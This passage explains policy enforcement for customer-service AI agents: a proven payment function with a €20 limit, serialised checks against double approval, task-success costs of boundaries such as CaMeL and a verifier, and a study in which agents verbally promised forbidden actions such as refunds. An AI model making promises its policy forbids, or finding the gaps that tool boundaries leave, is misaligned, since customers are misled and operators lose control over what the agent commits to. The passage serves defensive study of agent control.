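A proof about the payment function remains valid when the shop changes the model or rewrites the prompt, as long as the function is the only way to pay. The function must also handle each order's payments one at a time. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests against the same earlier total and approve both.

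How much a boundary reduces task success depends mainly on what it forbids. Agent-C slightly raised the safe success rate of strong models, whereas CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of completed banking tasks. Yang and Shi cite a study of airline tasks in which a verifier checked the agent's actions against the conversation. The verifier raised the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. The €20 rule should reduce task success only slightly, because it affects only payments and offers a permitted route through staff.

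A boundary around tools doesn't cover what the agent tells customers. If the refund agent promised a customer €500, the payment function would block the payment, but the customer would still have the promise in writing. Yang and Shi had a language model judge the conversations from two single-agent runs. It flagged 15.0% of the successful conversations in one run and 9.9% in the other for possible verbal breaches of the policy, such as promising a forbidden action. They treat these figures as upper limits.
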